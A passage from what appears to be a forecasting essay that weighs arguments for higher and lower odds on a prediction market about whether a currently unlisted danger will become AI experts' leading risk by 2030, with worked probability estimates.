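The best argument for a higher figure is that AI may change more before 2030 than it has since 2023. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that is right, researchers in 2030 will have had years of experience with systems that nobody had used when the market opened, and their main worry might come from something earlier systems could not do. One expert quoted by MIT said that dangerous capabilities emerge as AI systems grow, which makes them hard to predict. The Forum's record, which covers mostly familiar problems such as weather and migration, would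 then be a poor guide. A danger that appeared suddenly and did visible damage could create a consensus among experts and become the leading risk at the same time.

Suppose this argument raises the chance of a consensus to 25% on the strict reading and 60% on the middle one, and leaves it at 90% on the loose one. Suppose it also raises the chance that the leading risk is unlisted to 15%, 25% and 45%, respectively. Multiplying the two chances for each reading gives forecasts of 3.75%, 15% and 40.5%, which average about 17% with the same weights. That average is much higher than before but still well below the market's price.

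### The case for a lower figure

The main argument for a lower figure is that only four years remain, and a danger must be discovered, described and debated before thousands of researchers can rank it first. That process can be slow. Gradual disempowerment had respectable precursors and a widely discussed paper in 2025, but almost two years later it doesn't rank first in any of the major surveys. A danger that nobody has yet described would have to gain support much faster.

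Broad categories make a yes even less likely. If an AI system did something in 2028 that surprised everyone, most researchers would probably call it misalignment, misuse or a dangerous capability, and they would often be right. The unpredictable capabilities that the same MIT expert mentioned already have their own category. The market's creator has also fitted surprises into existing categories, and he can resolve the market to no whenever researchers disagree.

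Someone who found this convincing might put the chance of a consensus at 5%, 25% and 85% on the three readings, and the chance that the leading risk is an unlisted one at 1%, 3% and 8%. If they also thought the author unlikely to be generous and weighted the three readings at 40%, 50% and 10%, their forecast would be about 1%.

For now, the case for a lower estimate seems stronger than the case for a higher one, because the higher one depends on a danger that hasn't yet appeared in any survey. That could change quickly. If an open survey in 2027 or 2028 found even 5% of researchers naming the same unfamiliar danger, that danger would have about half the support that malicious use had in 2024, and a 5% forecast for an unlisted risk would be too low.
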